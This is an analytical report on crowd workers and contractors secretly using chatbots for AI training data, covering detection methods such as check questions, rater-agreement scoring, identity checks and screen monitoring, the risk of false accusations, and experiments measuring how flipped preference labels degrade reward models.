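*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports how 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, described their experience between August 2025 and March 2026. One hundred of them had collected written answers from crowd workers, including 38 who did so to train machine-learning models. Of the hundred, 44 had noticed chatbot use.

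This means that 44 researchers had seen it at least once, not that 44% of the answers came from chatbots. The figure could be too high, because researchers with a chatbot problem had more reason to reply, or too low, because some may not have looked. Among those with more than five years of experience, 60% had noticed it.

Almost all of the 44 had expected the problem. Ten took no precautions, and five of them said they were unsure what to do. After finding chatbot answers, 57% of the 44 excluded them, but 14% kept them in the data without special treatment. Velutharambath and colleagues also found that nine of their own 155 respondents had used AI to fill in parts of the survey, which had not asked them to avoid it.

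### The dismissals at OpenAI's contractors

In September 2026 Cox reported that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. He interviewed three people on OpenAI projects, two of them from Mercor. These projects can involve more than ten thousand people.

Contractors on these projects may not use AI. The leaked instructions for reviewers extend the ban to Grammarly and AI translation. Reviewers may not run a suspicious text through an AI detector, because detectors "are not reliable". They must look for repetitive wording, unusually fast work and punctuation typical of chatbots, such as too many em dashes, and then "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". The instructions also forbid them to tell contractors what made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

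The ban on detectors is consistent with Veselovsky and colleagues' experience with GPTZero, although that was three years earlier. Keeping the reasons secret probably makes it harder to evade the reviewers, but it also leaves a contractor who writes stiffly or often uses em dashes unable to answer the accusation.

One contractor said people use AI "all the time" and that it is "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Another of Cox's sources knew of dismissals. In chat channels where contractors ask each other for advice, many post an example and ask whether it is AI-generated, and one of the three said the answer is usually yes.

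Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes experts once it confirms they have used one. It also said it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse. This need not conflict with the ban on detectors, because some of its tools monitor the contractor's computer instead of analyzing the text. Cox reported that OpenAI declined to comment.

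None of this evidence shows what share of contractors used chatbots. The contractor who said that "tons" of people had been caught was talking about a group of thousands and gave no count. Somebody had already found the examples in the chat channels suspicious, so most of them probably do involve AI use, whatever the overall rate. The leaked rules show that their writers expected AI use, but a vendor would write much the same rules whether 1% or 40% of its contractors were using it.

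Even with a complete list of dismissals, estimating how many contractors used AI would require knowing what share of them reviewers catch. Suppose a project with 10,000 contractors dismissed 100 for using AI, and all 100 had done it. The rate of AI use would be 1% if reviewers caught everyone, but 10% if they caught one in ten, with 900 users still at work.

### Why raters turn to chatbots

One of the dismissed contractors showed Cox what they described as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. The contractor told him they had only wanted "a little boost" from AI, and had felt no joy in the work or sense of contributing to society.

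Low pay may not have been why this contractor used AI. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) mentions reports that some OpenAI assignments paid more than $50 an hour, though it doesn't say what the contractor earned.

Others used chatbots because they were short of time. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for the article that 科技迷M republished in Chinese. Almost all of those at Mercor told him that as a project went on, the demands grew, the time allowed shrank and the pay fell. One of them, a retail expert, had to write requests that an AI model couldn't handle. The time she was allowed for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched off Insightful, the program that monitored her computer, and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her request so that they couldn't answer it.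 Then she asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded like AI and, if it did, to make it sound more human.

It is hard to say how this affected the data. If the model failed on the request, the request was useful whoever wrote it. But the client was also paying for a retail expert's knowledge of where models go wrong in retail, and may instead have received a chatbot's guess about its own weaknesses. If many raters ask the same chatbot, they are likely to get similar guesses.

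Chris, a screenwriter on other Mercor projects, dealt with the same pressure by doing some of his work unpaid. He switched Insightful off while he read the instructions and whenever he ran over the allotted time, so his recorded times were shorter than his real ones. A reviewer who treats very fast work as a sign of AI use could easily suspect someone like him, even though he worked longer than he charged for.

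Like the time limits for Google's raters, these deadlines are mainly evidence about rushed work, but subcontracting makes the cause harder for the developer to see. When a rater meets a deadline by using a chatbot, the deadline looks reasonable to everyone higher up the chain. It is not public whether Mercor or its client set the retail expert's limits.

### A rater who chose the worst answer

One contractor told Cox that they sometimes clicked at random and sometimes picked the worst answer to sabotage the training, which a ban on chatbots would not prevent. The contractor had felt guilty about doing this kind of work at first, and said it felt like "getting paid to make AI worse".

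A single saboteur among hundreds of raters probably doesn't make much difference. If 82% of careful raters prefer the better of two answers, one person in 300 who always picks the other reduces that share to about 81.7%. The effect would be larger if many raters did the same, and some have a motive. An Emmy-winning documentary director, quoted in Dzieza's article, compared the work to being handed a shovel to dig one's own grave, and Mimi, a screenwriter who trains models for Mercor, said everybody felt this way. Resenting the work is very different from sabotaging it, though, and Cox's source is one person. Most raters who dislike the work also need the money and have a lot to lose if a reviewer catches them.

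### What the developer loses

Chatbot answers are often good when judged one at a time. In the Prolific experiments, summaries that the classifier attributed to chatbots kept 40% of the abstract's essential keywords, compared with 31% for human summaries. Workers who were directly asked not to use AI kept fewer keywords than others. In the study of 928 Prolific participants, those flagged for pasting or outsourcing also outperformed the rest. A reviewer who grades each piece separately may therefore give the best marks to raters who used a chatbot.

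The loss of variety is visible only when someone compares many answers. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* reports that summaries attributed to chatbots scored 45.6% for similarity to one another, compared with 27.1% for human ones. Veselovsky and colleagues thought this similarity also made ChatGPT's text easy for their classifier to recognize.

Xu and Malkin found the same pattern in opinions. When their survey asked people whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected chatbot users named a scientist, including six who chose Alan Turing and five who chose Leonardo da Vinci. Only one of the other 153 participants did so, and they most often chose a relative or a friend. When the survey asked what drone operators should do with people's data, the suspected chatbot answers covered more points, with a median of four compared with one, but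 their wording was more alike. Only 11% of them included a request to delete the data, compared with 30% of the other answers.

That last difference would worry a developer who wants to know what people prefer, because the suspected answers look more thorough than the human ones but underreport something that nearly a third of the people cared about. But the two groups may have had different opinions to begin with, since nobody was randomly assigned to use a chatbot. Rilla and colleagues add that chatbots tend to reproduce Western cultural norms, so a developer who pays for a diverse group of raters may get less diverse answers if those raters use chatbots. Some researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues thought the harm would be particularly great for languages with little data.

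How much of a rater's judgement is lost depends on what the chatbot does. A nurse in Manila might decide for herself which of two medical answers is safer, then ask a chatbot to correct the English in her explanation. This changes her wording but not her judgement. In the 2026 survey, half of the researchers who answered a question on this could think of cases where some AI help would be acceptable, most often polishing grammar. The rules for OpenAI's reviewers don't allow even that, perhaps because a reviewer can't tell from the text whether the chatbot corrected the explanation or made the choice.

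When a rater copies a chatbot's choice, the developer loses an independent judgement. In the earlier example, each rater picks the better answer 75% of the time, and the developer keeps the majority's choice. If each rater instead has a one-in-three chance of copying the same chatbot, which is also right 75% of the time, the majority becomes less reliable on the pairs that the chatbot gets wrong. On those pairs, a rater has a two-in-three chance of judging independently and then a 75% chance of being right, which gives a 50% chance overall. The majority's choice is therefore no better than a coin flip on those pairs, however many raters vote.

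| How the raters decide | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 11 is right |
|---|---|---|
| All independently | 84% | 97% |
| One in three asks a chatbot that is right 75% of the time | 82% | 87% |
| One in three asks a chatbot that is right 90% of the time | 88% | 95% |

With three raters, the damage is small, and a chatbot better than the raters improves the result. With eleven, even that chatbot does some harm, because the extra votes can no longer correct its mistakes. The example assumes that the chatbot always gives the same verdict on the same pair. Raters who used different chatbots would stay independent to the extent that the chatbots make different mistakes.

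Cox connects the dismissals with model collapse, in which models trained on AI-generated text get worse and worse. International Business Times notes that his report does not prove this has happened to OpenAI's models. The risk is clearest for example answers, which a model learns to imitate word for word. In a preference pair, the rater contributes only a choice between two answers. If a chatbot made that choice, the harm would come through the reward model, which would learn the chatbot's preferences, possibly including one for text like its own.

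## Detection: check questions, comparison between raters, and identity checks

A preference label is only a choice between two answers, so a careful rater, a hurried one and a chatbot can all produce the same label. Vendors and developers therefore look for bad work indirectly, by testing raters on questions with known answers, comparing their labels with other people's, and trying to verify who is doing the work. The first two methods would be just as useful for a developer's own staff, but identity checks would be less useful because a developer that shares an office with its raters already knows who they are.

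### Estimating care from check questions

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu and colleagues describe a rater with a single number, θ (theta), which is the probability that the rater judges a given pair carefully. The rest of the time, the rater picks at random. If p is the probability that a careful rater prefers answer A, then

P(rater picks A) = θp + (1 − θ)/2

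On a check question whose answer is certain, p is 1, so the chance of a correct answer is (1 + θ)/2. If a rater gets 45 out of 50 check questions right, the estimate of θ is 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. This rater was probably careless on about one task in five, even though only one answer in ten was wrong, because half of all random picks are right by luck. With only 50 questions, the true value of θ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.97.

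Check questions need near-certain answers. Suppose only 80% of careful raters would pick the "correct" answer to each of the 50 questions. Someone with a θ of 0.8 would then score about 74%, while someone who was always careful would score 80% and someone who always guessed would score 50%. Because these scores are so close together, the margin of error on θ grows from about 0.17 to about 0.4, and the vendor would need six times as many questions to restore the original precision. It would also penalize some raters for an honest difference of opinion.

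Check questions must also look like ordinary tasks, or raters can save their effort for the checks. Scale's check questions for OpenAI in 2019 gradually stopped looking like ordinary tasks as the model's summaries changed. To create check questions, Liu and colleagues suggest using an existing reward model to select the pairs it is most certain about, then having experts remove any bad ones. They tested a reward model called Skywork on six preference datasets. In most of the datasets, it matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. They recommend a few tens to a hundred check questions, since raters can more easily learn to recognize a small set.

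A weakness of the method is that the most certain pairs are usually easy. A hurried rater may see at a glance which answer is better, and a chatbot will probably get it right too. In the model, θ is the same for every task, but raters may take less care, or know less, when the question is difficult, so a perfect score on easy chemistry questions doesn't show that someone can judge hard ones.

Check questions can also miss raters who take shortcuts. A rater who always picks the longer answer will pass every check where the longer answer is better. The vendor could include checks where the shorter answer is better, but it would have to suspect this shortcut first.

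### How a bonus changes the rater's effort

A rater on flat pay gains nothing by reading more closely until someone notices the poor work. Liu and colleagues analyze a common remedy, a bonus for raters whose estimated θ is above a pass mark. The bonus most influences raters near the mark, because a little more care noticeably improves their chance of earning it. Raters well above the mark can relax without much risk, while those far below it would have to work much harder to have any chance.

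Adding check questions gives a more precise estimate of each rater's accuracy, but raters can respond by changing how hard they work. Suppose that with 25 questions, 10% of the raters who work at the level the company wants still fail through bad luck. If they kept the same margin above the pass mark, their failure rate would fall exponentially as questions were added, to roughly 0.5% with 100 questions. But a more precise test also lets raters save effort by working closer to the pass mark, which makes them more likely to fail through bad luck.

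A rater adds effort until the benefit of a little more care falls to its cost. With n check questions, that benefit is the bonus multiplied by a bell curve centered on the pass mark, with a width of about 1/√n and a height proportional to √n. As n grows, the rater's safety margin above the pass mark shrinks roughly as √(log n / n). To keep raters at its target, the company must move the pass mark closer to that target, so the share of raters who fail shrinks only as 1/√(n log n). Going from 25 to 100 questions then cuts the failure rate from 10% to about 4%, rather than to the 0.5% expected if the margin stayed fixed.

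The company's loss, compared with being able to observe effort directly, shrinks at the same rate. Liu and colleagues prove that no pass mark can guarantee a faster rate under their assumptions. If the company instead pays in proportion to the average score, the loss shrinks faster, as 1/n, so four times as many questions cut it to a quarter. But the company then has less control over the minimum effort a rater will choose.

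These results assume that raters dislike uncertain pay, understand the bonus and adjust their effort to it. If a vendor pays late or bans people unpredictably, its raters have less reason to believe that careful work will earn the bonus, so they may not adjust their effort.

### Ninety raters on Prolific

Liu and colleagues compared two kinds of check question. They hired 90 people on Prolific and asked each to choose the safer answer in nine pairs, two of which were check questions. For half the raters, the check questions looked like the other pairs. For the other half, the same two pairs came with an explicit instruction, such as "Please select Response 1 to receive the bonus." All raters could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting both check questions right.

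The researchers then looked at accuracy on the remaining seven pairs, which also had fairly clear answers.

| Type of check question | Accuracy of raters who passed both | Accuracy of raters who failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary task | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The larger gap suggests that ordinary-looking checks are better at identifying careful raters, which makes sense because following an explicit instruction takes only a moment's attention. But one pair out of seven is worth 14 points, and there were only 45 raters in each half, so the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance. The experiment also can't show whether a bonus makes raters more careful, because all 90 were offered the same bonus.

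Two check questions are too few to judge an individual rater. Someone who guesses every time has a 25% chance of passing both, while someone who answers 92.2% of clear questions correctly has a 15% chance of failing at least one. The raters who failed still got about four-fifths of the other pairs right, so a vendor that dismissed them all would lose a lot of usable work.

### An expert's second opinion, or the rater's own

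A vendor without check questions can ask an expert to label some of the same pairs as a rater and count how often the two agree. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu et al.) compares this with a cheaper method, in which the vendor shows the rater some pairs twice and counts how often the two answers match.

Expert review works poorly when a pair is a close call. Suppose 80% of careful people, experts included, prefer answer A. A careful rater and an expert will both pick A 64% of the time and both pick B 4% of the time, so they will agree on 68% of such pairs. A rater who flips a coin will agree with the expert on 50%. A rater who is careful on 80% of tasks and flips a coin on the rest will agree on 64.4%, which is hard to distinguish from 68% without checking a great many pairs.

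When a rater answers the same pair twice, differences in opinion between people can't explain a mismatch between the two answers. Careful raters may still change their minds, and the table is based on the assumption that they do so on 5% of pairs.

| Share of tasks the rater does carefully | Agreement with an expert | Agreement with own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 68% | 95% |
| 80% | 64% | 86% |
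| 0% | 50% | 50% |

Liu and colleagues used preference probabilities from four real datasets to estimate how many labels an expert would need to review. For three of the datasets, even under optimistic assumptions, the expert would need to review between 100 and 500 labels per rater to reduce the combined risk of passing a careless rater and failing a careful one to a reasonable level. Far fewer were enough for the fourth dataset, where most pairs had a clear winner. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week and the company wants a weekly assessment, experts would have to redo a large part of the work. The company could hire the experts as raters instead, but it would then need a way to assess them.

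Repeating questions looks much better in these calculations, but only because careless raters in the model answer at random. Real raters will be consistent if they always pick the longer answer, get the same verdict from a chatbot both times, or recognize the pair and remember their earlier choice. The method is also unfair to raters who change their minds for a good reason. Repeated questions are therefore useful for catching random clicking, but experts still need to check whether a rater has consistently misunderstood the instructions.

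### Comparing raters when some copy a chatbot

A vendor can also score raters by how often they agree with each other, without knowing the right answers. But raters who copy the same chatbot get high scores because their answers match, and one person with three accounts can look like three reliable raters for the same reason.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to discount this kind of agreement. The company has a chatbot label the pairs, then groups them by the chatbot's answer. Within each group, it measures how often two raters agree on the same pair and subtracts how often they would agree if their choices were unrelated.

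Suppose the chatbot prefers answer A in each of 100 pairs. Two careful raters each pick A on 70 of them, and they agree on 80. If their choices were unrelated, they would agree on about 58 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). The 22 extra agreements suggest that both raters noticed something about the answers that the chatbot missed. Two raters who copied the chatbot would pick A every time and agree on all 100 pairs. Comparing their answers to different pairs would also give 100% agreement, so they would have no extra agreements and their score would be zero.

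A strong version of this method would catch anyone who used a chatbot in any way, but it assumes that the company's chatbot accounts for all the similarity between the raters' chatbot answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption with five language models and found that it usually failed. Even two answers from the same model had similarities that a third answer from that model did not account for.

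A weaker assumption held up better. With the chatbot's answer accounted for, human raters still agreed with each other more than copied answers agreed with human ones or with other copied answers, provided the company used the same model as the cheating raters. This is enough to deter raters who work honestly on some tasks and copy or guess on the rest. It is not guaranteed to deter raters who form an opinion first and then combine it with the chatbot's, although they may be doing some of the work the company wants.

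The researchers tested the method on 10,461 preference pairs, each judged by two ordinary raters and two experts from Prolific. They replaced up to 20% of the raters with simulated ones who copied GPT-4, up to 20% with random guessers, and up to 20% with raters who nearly always gave the most common answer. On average, the method ranked a randomly chosen real rater above a randomly chosen cheat 85% of the time, compared with 65% to 70% for four other methods. In their worst tenth of trials, those four scored 45% or below, which is worse than chance. The new method scored at least 77% in nine out of ten trials.

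The method beat the best alternative by only one or two points on three sets of labels for hateful, offensive or toxic comments. Older methods can work better when few raters use chatbots or when each uses a different model, because their answers then differ from the other raters' answers. If the company doesn't know which model the raters use, Zhang and colleagues suggest trying several and taking each rater's lowest score.

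The method's performance against real cheats is less certain. The simulated cheats copied answers from 2023 and 2024 models on every task, and the researchers had to treat all the original raters as honest. Some of these raters scored lower than the average cheat, perhaps because they had harder questions or had cheated too. If chatbots become much better judges than people, the remaining agreement between people may reflect shared mistakes, and the method could reward raters for making them.

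The method also requires several people to judge the same pairs, which raises the cost of each finished label. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a language model can replace one rater in a group without significantly changing the group's behavior. If a model can do this, a vendor would learn little from comparing the model's labels with other raters' labels.

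### Recognizing a machine's judgement without any text

A detector for AI-written text has almost nothing to examine when a rater submits only a choice or a score. *Who's Your Judge?* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that instead looks for habits in how language models judge. It combines the scores with features of the answers being rated, including length, sentence structure, readability and how confident the wording is. A small language model adds ratings of style and format. If a rater's scores follow these features as a chatbot's do, the detector counts this as evidence of chatbot use, which it adds up over several judgements.

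The researchers tested the detector on two NVIDIA datasets, HelpSteer2, in which people scored each answer on several qualities, and HelpSteer3, in which they gave one preference for each pair of answers. They added judgements from a range of language models. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of machine-made judgements that the detector finds with the share of judgements it flags that are machine-made. Guessing scores about 50.

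| What the detector examines | F1 score |
|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, four answers with several scores each | up to 99.8 |
| HelpSteer2, judgements from several different models mixed together | as low as 66.9 |
| HelpSteer3, one preference | 63.9 |
| HelpSteer3, four preferences | up to 74.0 |
| HelpSteer3, sixteen preferences | 85.0 |

Cheating is much harder to detect in preference pairs than in detailed scores, and a single preference is weak evidence that a rater cheated. A longer record helps, but only if most of the answers in it come from the same person. If two siblings share an account, one's chatbot answers could be mixed with the other's honest ones.

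Ordinary text detectors that the researchers adapted to this task scored between 50 and 55 on HelpSteer3, and a language model asked to spot machine-made judgements did no better than guessing. Their own detector did worse with larger models, commercial models and models whose answers people liked best. The last pattern is a problem for the method because developers train each new model to match human preferences more closely.

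Written justifications can make detection easier. Li and colleagues combined their detector with a text detector and tested the combination on reviews of scientific papers, which include both scores and comments. With only 60 training examples, the combination scored 74.6, compared with 67.2 for text alone and 64.4 for scores alone. A vendor that collects written reasons for preferences could try the same approach, though the two detectors would give conflicting results for a rater who chose honestly and used a chatbot only to write the reason.

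### Documents, faces and locations

None of the methods so far can establish who did the work. Vendors try to do so with identity checks before the first task, and sometimes again later. Outlier's *Community Guidelines* tell raters to work alone, and forbid them from sharing, buying or selling accounts, or using a VPN to mislead the platform about their location.

Under Outlier's *Working Location Policy* (2024), a rater on a generative AI project may have to upload a government ID, which determines the rater's "Primary Country". Raters may work only from that country, and Outlier may pause the account of anyone who tries to work elsewhere. Outlier also collects IP addresses and device identifiers, according to its *Privacy Policy* (2023). An outside screening company may give Outlier a rater's name, date of birth, address and photograph.

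A photograph of an ID can be stolen, so Mindrift, another AI training platform, also asks applicants to look into the camera and move their heads as instructed, according to its guide *Let's get real*. This makes it harder to pass with a still photograph, but account holders can still verify themselves and then hand over the password. Handshake AI's *Identity verification and account authenticity* says the company may check qualifications as well as identity and location, and may ask people to verify themselves again later. Repeated checks make renting an account less convenient because the holder has to be available each time, but a holder who receives half the earnings has a good reason to cooperate.

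Location checks have a similar weakness. The internet addresses of commercial VPNs are well known, so platforms can block them. Felix, the dealer who offered to open a Spanish Outlier account, instead used a residential proxy, which made his connection look as if it came from an ordinary home in Spain. AlgorithmWatch reports that he got as far as the ID check with this and a real Spanish phone number, and that the reporters ended the test there.

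Intermediaries can complicate this process. Outlier's privacy policy allows a "business partner" to set up accounts, and the partner's administrator may be able to see and control the information in them. According to a help page from EBIT, which appears to act as an intermediary for Outlier raters, ID verification became necessary because people had misused accounts with VPNs. The page says that an external company checks the ID and that neither EBIT nor Outlier collects the information. A developer at the top of such a chain relies on a check by a company it may never have heard of. Outlier says it may share personal information with clients to show that it has confirmed a rater's identity, but the client learns only that the account holder passed a check before starting work.

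### Watching the screen

Some vendors monitor raters' computers after they log in. Mercor uses Insightful, which records working time, takes a few screenshots an hour and collects activity signals. Mercor says this helps confirm that the hours are real and that the person it hired did the work. It also says that it reviews time logs every week and may deduct hours if the screenshots show no activity or unrelated tasks, or if the rater used AI where the project forbids it.

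Occasional screenshots are more likely to catch repeated chatbot use than a single instance. Suppose the software takes six an hour at random moments, and a rater has a chatbot open for two minutes of each hour. The chance that at least one screenshot shows the chatbot is about 18% in any one hour, but more than 99.9% over 40 hours. A person or a program would still have to find it among 240 images. The monitoring also runs only while the timer does, so the retail expert at Mercor could switch it off before using Copilot and ChatGPT. A rater could also use a chatbot on a phone.

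It is unclear how closely vendors study the monitoring data they collect. In *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*, a Guardian article (Down, 2026), ten people who had worked for Outlier said that a program called Hubstaff constantly monitored them and could take screenshots of the websites they visited. A source at Scale AI said the company used it to pay people accurately, not to "actively monitor" them. If that is right, Hubstaff may catch someone who bills for an idle hour but miss someone who spends the hour copying from a chatbot.

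No independent test of Insightful or Hubstaff on rating work seems to be public, so there is no good estimate of how much cheating they catch. The software also creates a new privacy risk for honest raters. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* describes at least seven class-action lawsuits against Mercor in April 2026, which allege that a breach exposed contractors' interview recordings, facial data and screenshots of their computers. Raters who know about this may reasonably be reluctant to install such software, and a vendor that requires it may lose some of the experts it most wants to keep.

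### False accusations

Even an accurate test can flag many innocent people when few raters cheat. Suppose 500 of a project's 10,000 raters use a forbidden chatbot, and a test catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 4% of everyone else. It will flag 400 people who cheated and 380 who didn't. If the vendor dismisses everyone flagged, almost half of them will be innocent.

AI-text detectors have already caused this kind of harm in other fields. Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, has said that it wrongly flags 4% of sentences, according to Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* If those mistakes were independent, a human-written piece of 20 sentences would have a 56% chance of containing at least one flagged sentence. Vanderbilt University switched the detector off in 2023, estimating that it would wrongly flag hundreds of student papers a year. These figures are from an early generation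 of detectors, and a vendor could require much more than one flagged sentence before taking action. Even so, they help explain why OpenAI's contractors forbid reviewers to use such tools.

People accused of using AI because of a detector's result often cannot prove their innocence. A freelance writer called Mark told Gizmodo that a client of three years had accused him after a detector rated his article 95% likely to be AI-generated. He sent the client his timestamped draft but still lost the job, which had provided 90% of his income. Raters who type directly into a vendor's website may not even have a draft to show.

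Raters describe similar experiences with bans, though their accounts can rarely be checked. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes a worker in India who compared pairs of AI answers for Outlier for about three days, five hours a day. While the worker was waiting for $20 to $30 in pay, Outlier suspended the account for an alleged policy breach and did not properly answer questions. The anonymous Glassdoor review *Deactivated without warning after being invited to a better project* (2026) describes a rater who scored 5 out of 5 in a quality check, advanced to screening for a more advanced project, and was then permanently banned for alleged violations that included lip-syncing and unauthorized automation.

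Either vendor decision could have been right. A good quality score doesn't rule out chatbot use, since reviewers often like chatbot answers. But if the rater in the review was honest, the vendor removed someone whose work it had just rated as excellent. Wrongful bans can also affect the raters who remain. If they believe an unusual or unusually fast answer could cost them their income, they may start giving the answers they expect others to give. Agreement between raters would then rise, even though the labels would reflect less of their own judgement.

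Letting an accused rater appeal to a human reviewer would reduce the damage, especially if the vendor tested the rater on new tasks instead of relying on the original score. But a vendor with plenty of applicants may find it cheaper to replace the rater than to pay for an appeal.

### What the buyer can filter

A developer can do some of the checking itself by hiding check questions among the tasks it sends to the vendor, without telling anyone lower in the chain which ones they are. The results then measure the work of the whole chain, however many layers it has. This works only while the questions stay secret, so the developer has to keep replacing them.

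A developer can also compare new labels with the predictions of an existing reward model. Skywork usually matched the recorded labels on the pairs where its confidence was highest, so a rater who often disagrees with it on such pairs is worth checking. Automatically deleting the disagreements is riskier, because the developer may be paying for new labels to correct the old model's mistakes.

Another common idea is to keep only pairs on which several raters agree, but this discards honest disagreement too. Three careful raters will be unanimous about 86% of the time if 95% of careful people prefer one answer, but only 28% of the time if 60% prefer it. A developer who keeps only the unanimous pairs will therefore lose most of the close calls, even if nobody was careless. Filtering out inconsistent raters can also change the results, as it did for the judgements of harm that Ghafouri and colleagues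 studied.

How much a buyer can detect depends on what data the vendor passes on. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 records preferences on a scale from −3 to 3. When Li and colleagues reduced these ratings to a simple choice between two responses, as developers commonly do before training, the F1 score of their detector for machine-made preferences fell from 72.9 to 57.7. The detector also needs several judgements from the same rater to work well. A buyer who wants to look for machine-made preferences in similar data should therefore ask for the original ratings and a code for each rater, which the vendor can supply without revealing anyone's name.

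Some bad labels will get through these checks. Liu and colleagues cite research that found more than 20% noise in many preference datasets, though some of this may be honest disagreement. Developers can make training less sensitive to noise, for example with label smoothing, which treats each label as probably right instead of certainly right. This limits the influence of any one mistake but doesn't identify which labels are wrong.

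## Experiments that corrupt preference labels

The harm from undetected bad labels depends on how many a reward model can tolerate. Researchers usually test this by deliberately reversing some labels in an existing set of preference pairs and training a model on the result. These experiments measure how a known amount of bad labeling affects a model, whatever caused it. They do not involve vendors or vary the distance between developer and rater.

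### The algebra of flipped labels

Suppose a share p of careful raters prefers answer A to answer B, and someone then flips a share e of all labels at random. A's share of the labels becomes

p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

The first term is the share of labels that favored A and stayed that way, and the second is the share that flipped from B to A. If p is 0.8 and e is 0.2, A's share becomes 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. A reward model that fits these labels still scores A higher, but the reward margin, ln(p′/(1 − p′)), falls from 1.39 to 0.75.

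Flipping each label at random with probability e moves every preference towards 50%. If a share p of the original labels favours an answer, the expected share after flipping is p′, where p′ − 0.5 = (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5). The preferred answer therefore stays ahead until e reaches one half, when the labels for every pair are expected to split evenly.

Because half of all guesses are right, raters would have to guess on 60% of their tasks to flip 30% of the labels.

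The ranking of the answers also becomes harder to learn from a limited number of labels. The table's last column shows roughly how many times more labels a developer would need to be equally sure that A is ahead.

| Labels flipped | A's share of labels | Reward margin | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 1 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 1.9 times as many |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 3.8 times |
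| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 9.2 times |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 | 38.5 times |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

Increasing the share of flipped labels from 30% to 40% roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. A model trained on a fixed amount of data should therefore perform fairly well at first and then get worse quickly as that share grows.

### Two studies that appear to conflict

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) concluded in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that reward models are hardly affected until 30% to 40% of labels are wrong. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) reported in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* that a 10 percentage point increase in noise can lower a trained model's win rate by 30 percentage points.

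| | Shen and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they trained | Reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters | A summarizer and a chatbot with 770 million parameters, using direct preference optimization (DPO) |
| Labels before corruption | Four public datasets with errors of their own | Preferences of a larger reward model, which counted as the truth |
| Errors they added | Random flips | Random flips, or errors that fell mainly on close pairs |
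| What they measured | Pairwise accuracy | How often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's |

The conflict is partly one of emphasis. Gao and colleagues' results fit the pattern the algebra predicts. They saw losses of 20 to 30 points only when noise rose above 40%. Below 30%, each ten points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points, and even at 45% the trained model beat the starting model more than half the time.

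Shen and colleagues' conclusion is also a little generous. With 30% of labels flipped, 13 of their 16 combinations of model and dataset kept more than 90% of their best accuracy. But random guessing gives 50% accuracy, so a reward model that falls from 70% to 63% keeps 90% of its accuracy while losing about a third of its advantage over guessing. The worst result came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF, the public dataset that Anthropic's early crowd workers labeled. It kept 79% of its best accuracy, equivalent to a fall from 70% to about 55%.

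Errors in the test labels can also hide part of the damage, because the flipping formula applies to those labels too. If 15% of the test labels are wrong, a real ten-point drop in accuracy shows up as a seven-point drop.

The most important difference is what the two teams measured. Pairwise accuracy counts only which answer scores higher, so a predicted preference of 51% counts the same as one of 99%. Shen and colleagues found that as they flipped more labels, predicted preferences moved towards 50% but mostly stayed on the correct side.

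In DPO, the size of the preference determines how far training moves the model. With the settings that Gao and colleagues used, ideal training on a clean 80% preference for A over B multiplies the starting model's odds of producing A rather than B by 16. With 20% of labels flipped, the multiplier falls to 4.5, and with 40% flipped, to 1.6. Training still favors A, but the trained model now behaves much like the starting model, so its win rate against that model must approach 50%.

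A separate reward model can cause a similar problem. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to a model's typical answers, even if it ranks them accurately. A developer could multiply all the scores by a constant, but this would also magnify their errors.

### What pairwise accuracy misses

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) helps reconcile the two results because it measures accuracy and reward margins in the same models. Wu randomly flipped up to half of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF, trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels.

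The smaller model's margin halved when about 16% of labels were wrong, though its accuracy hardly changed. The larger model's margin halved when about 33% were wrong.

| Labels flipped | Fall in pairwise accuracy | Test pairs on which the model's preference reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

With 10% of the labels flipped, the reward model changed its preference on about one test pair in nine. Nearly as many of these changes were for the better as for the worse, so a developer tracking only accuracy would see almost no difference. Some of these reversals might also occur between two training runs on the same clean labels, so the flipped labels may not have caused all of them.

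By the formula, flipping 25% of the labels should be enough to halve any pair's margin, so the larger model held up better than predicted. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more noise. Developers typically use reward models with 7 billion parameters or more, so the exact thresholds may not apply to those models.

The reward models also came to rely more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. With half the labels flipped, it fell to 0.15, but the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, peaked at 0.39. Random mistakes can therefore make a reward model favor longer answers even if no rater cares about length.

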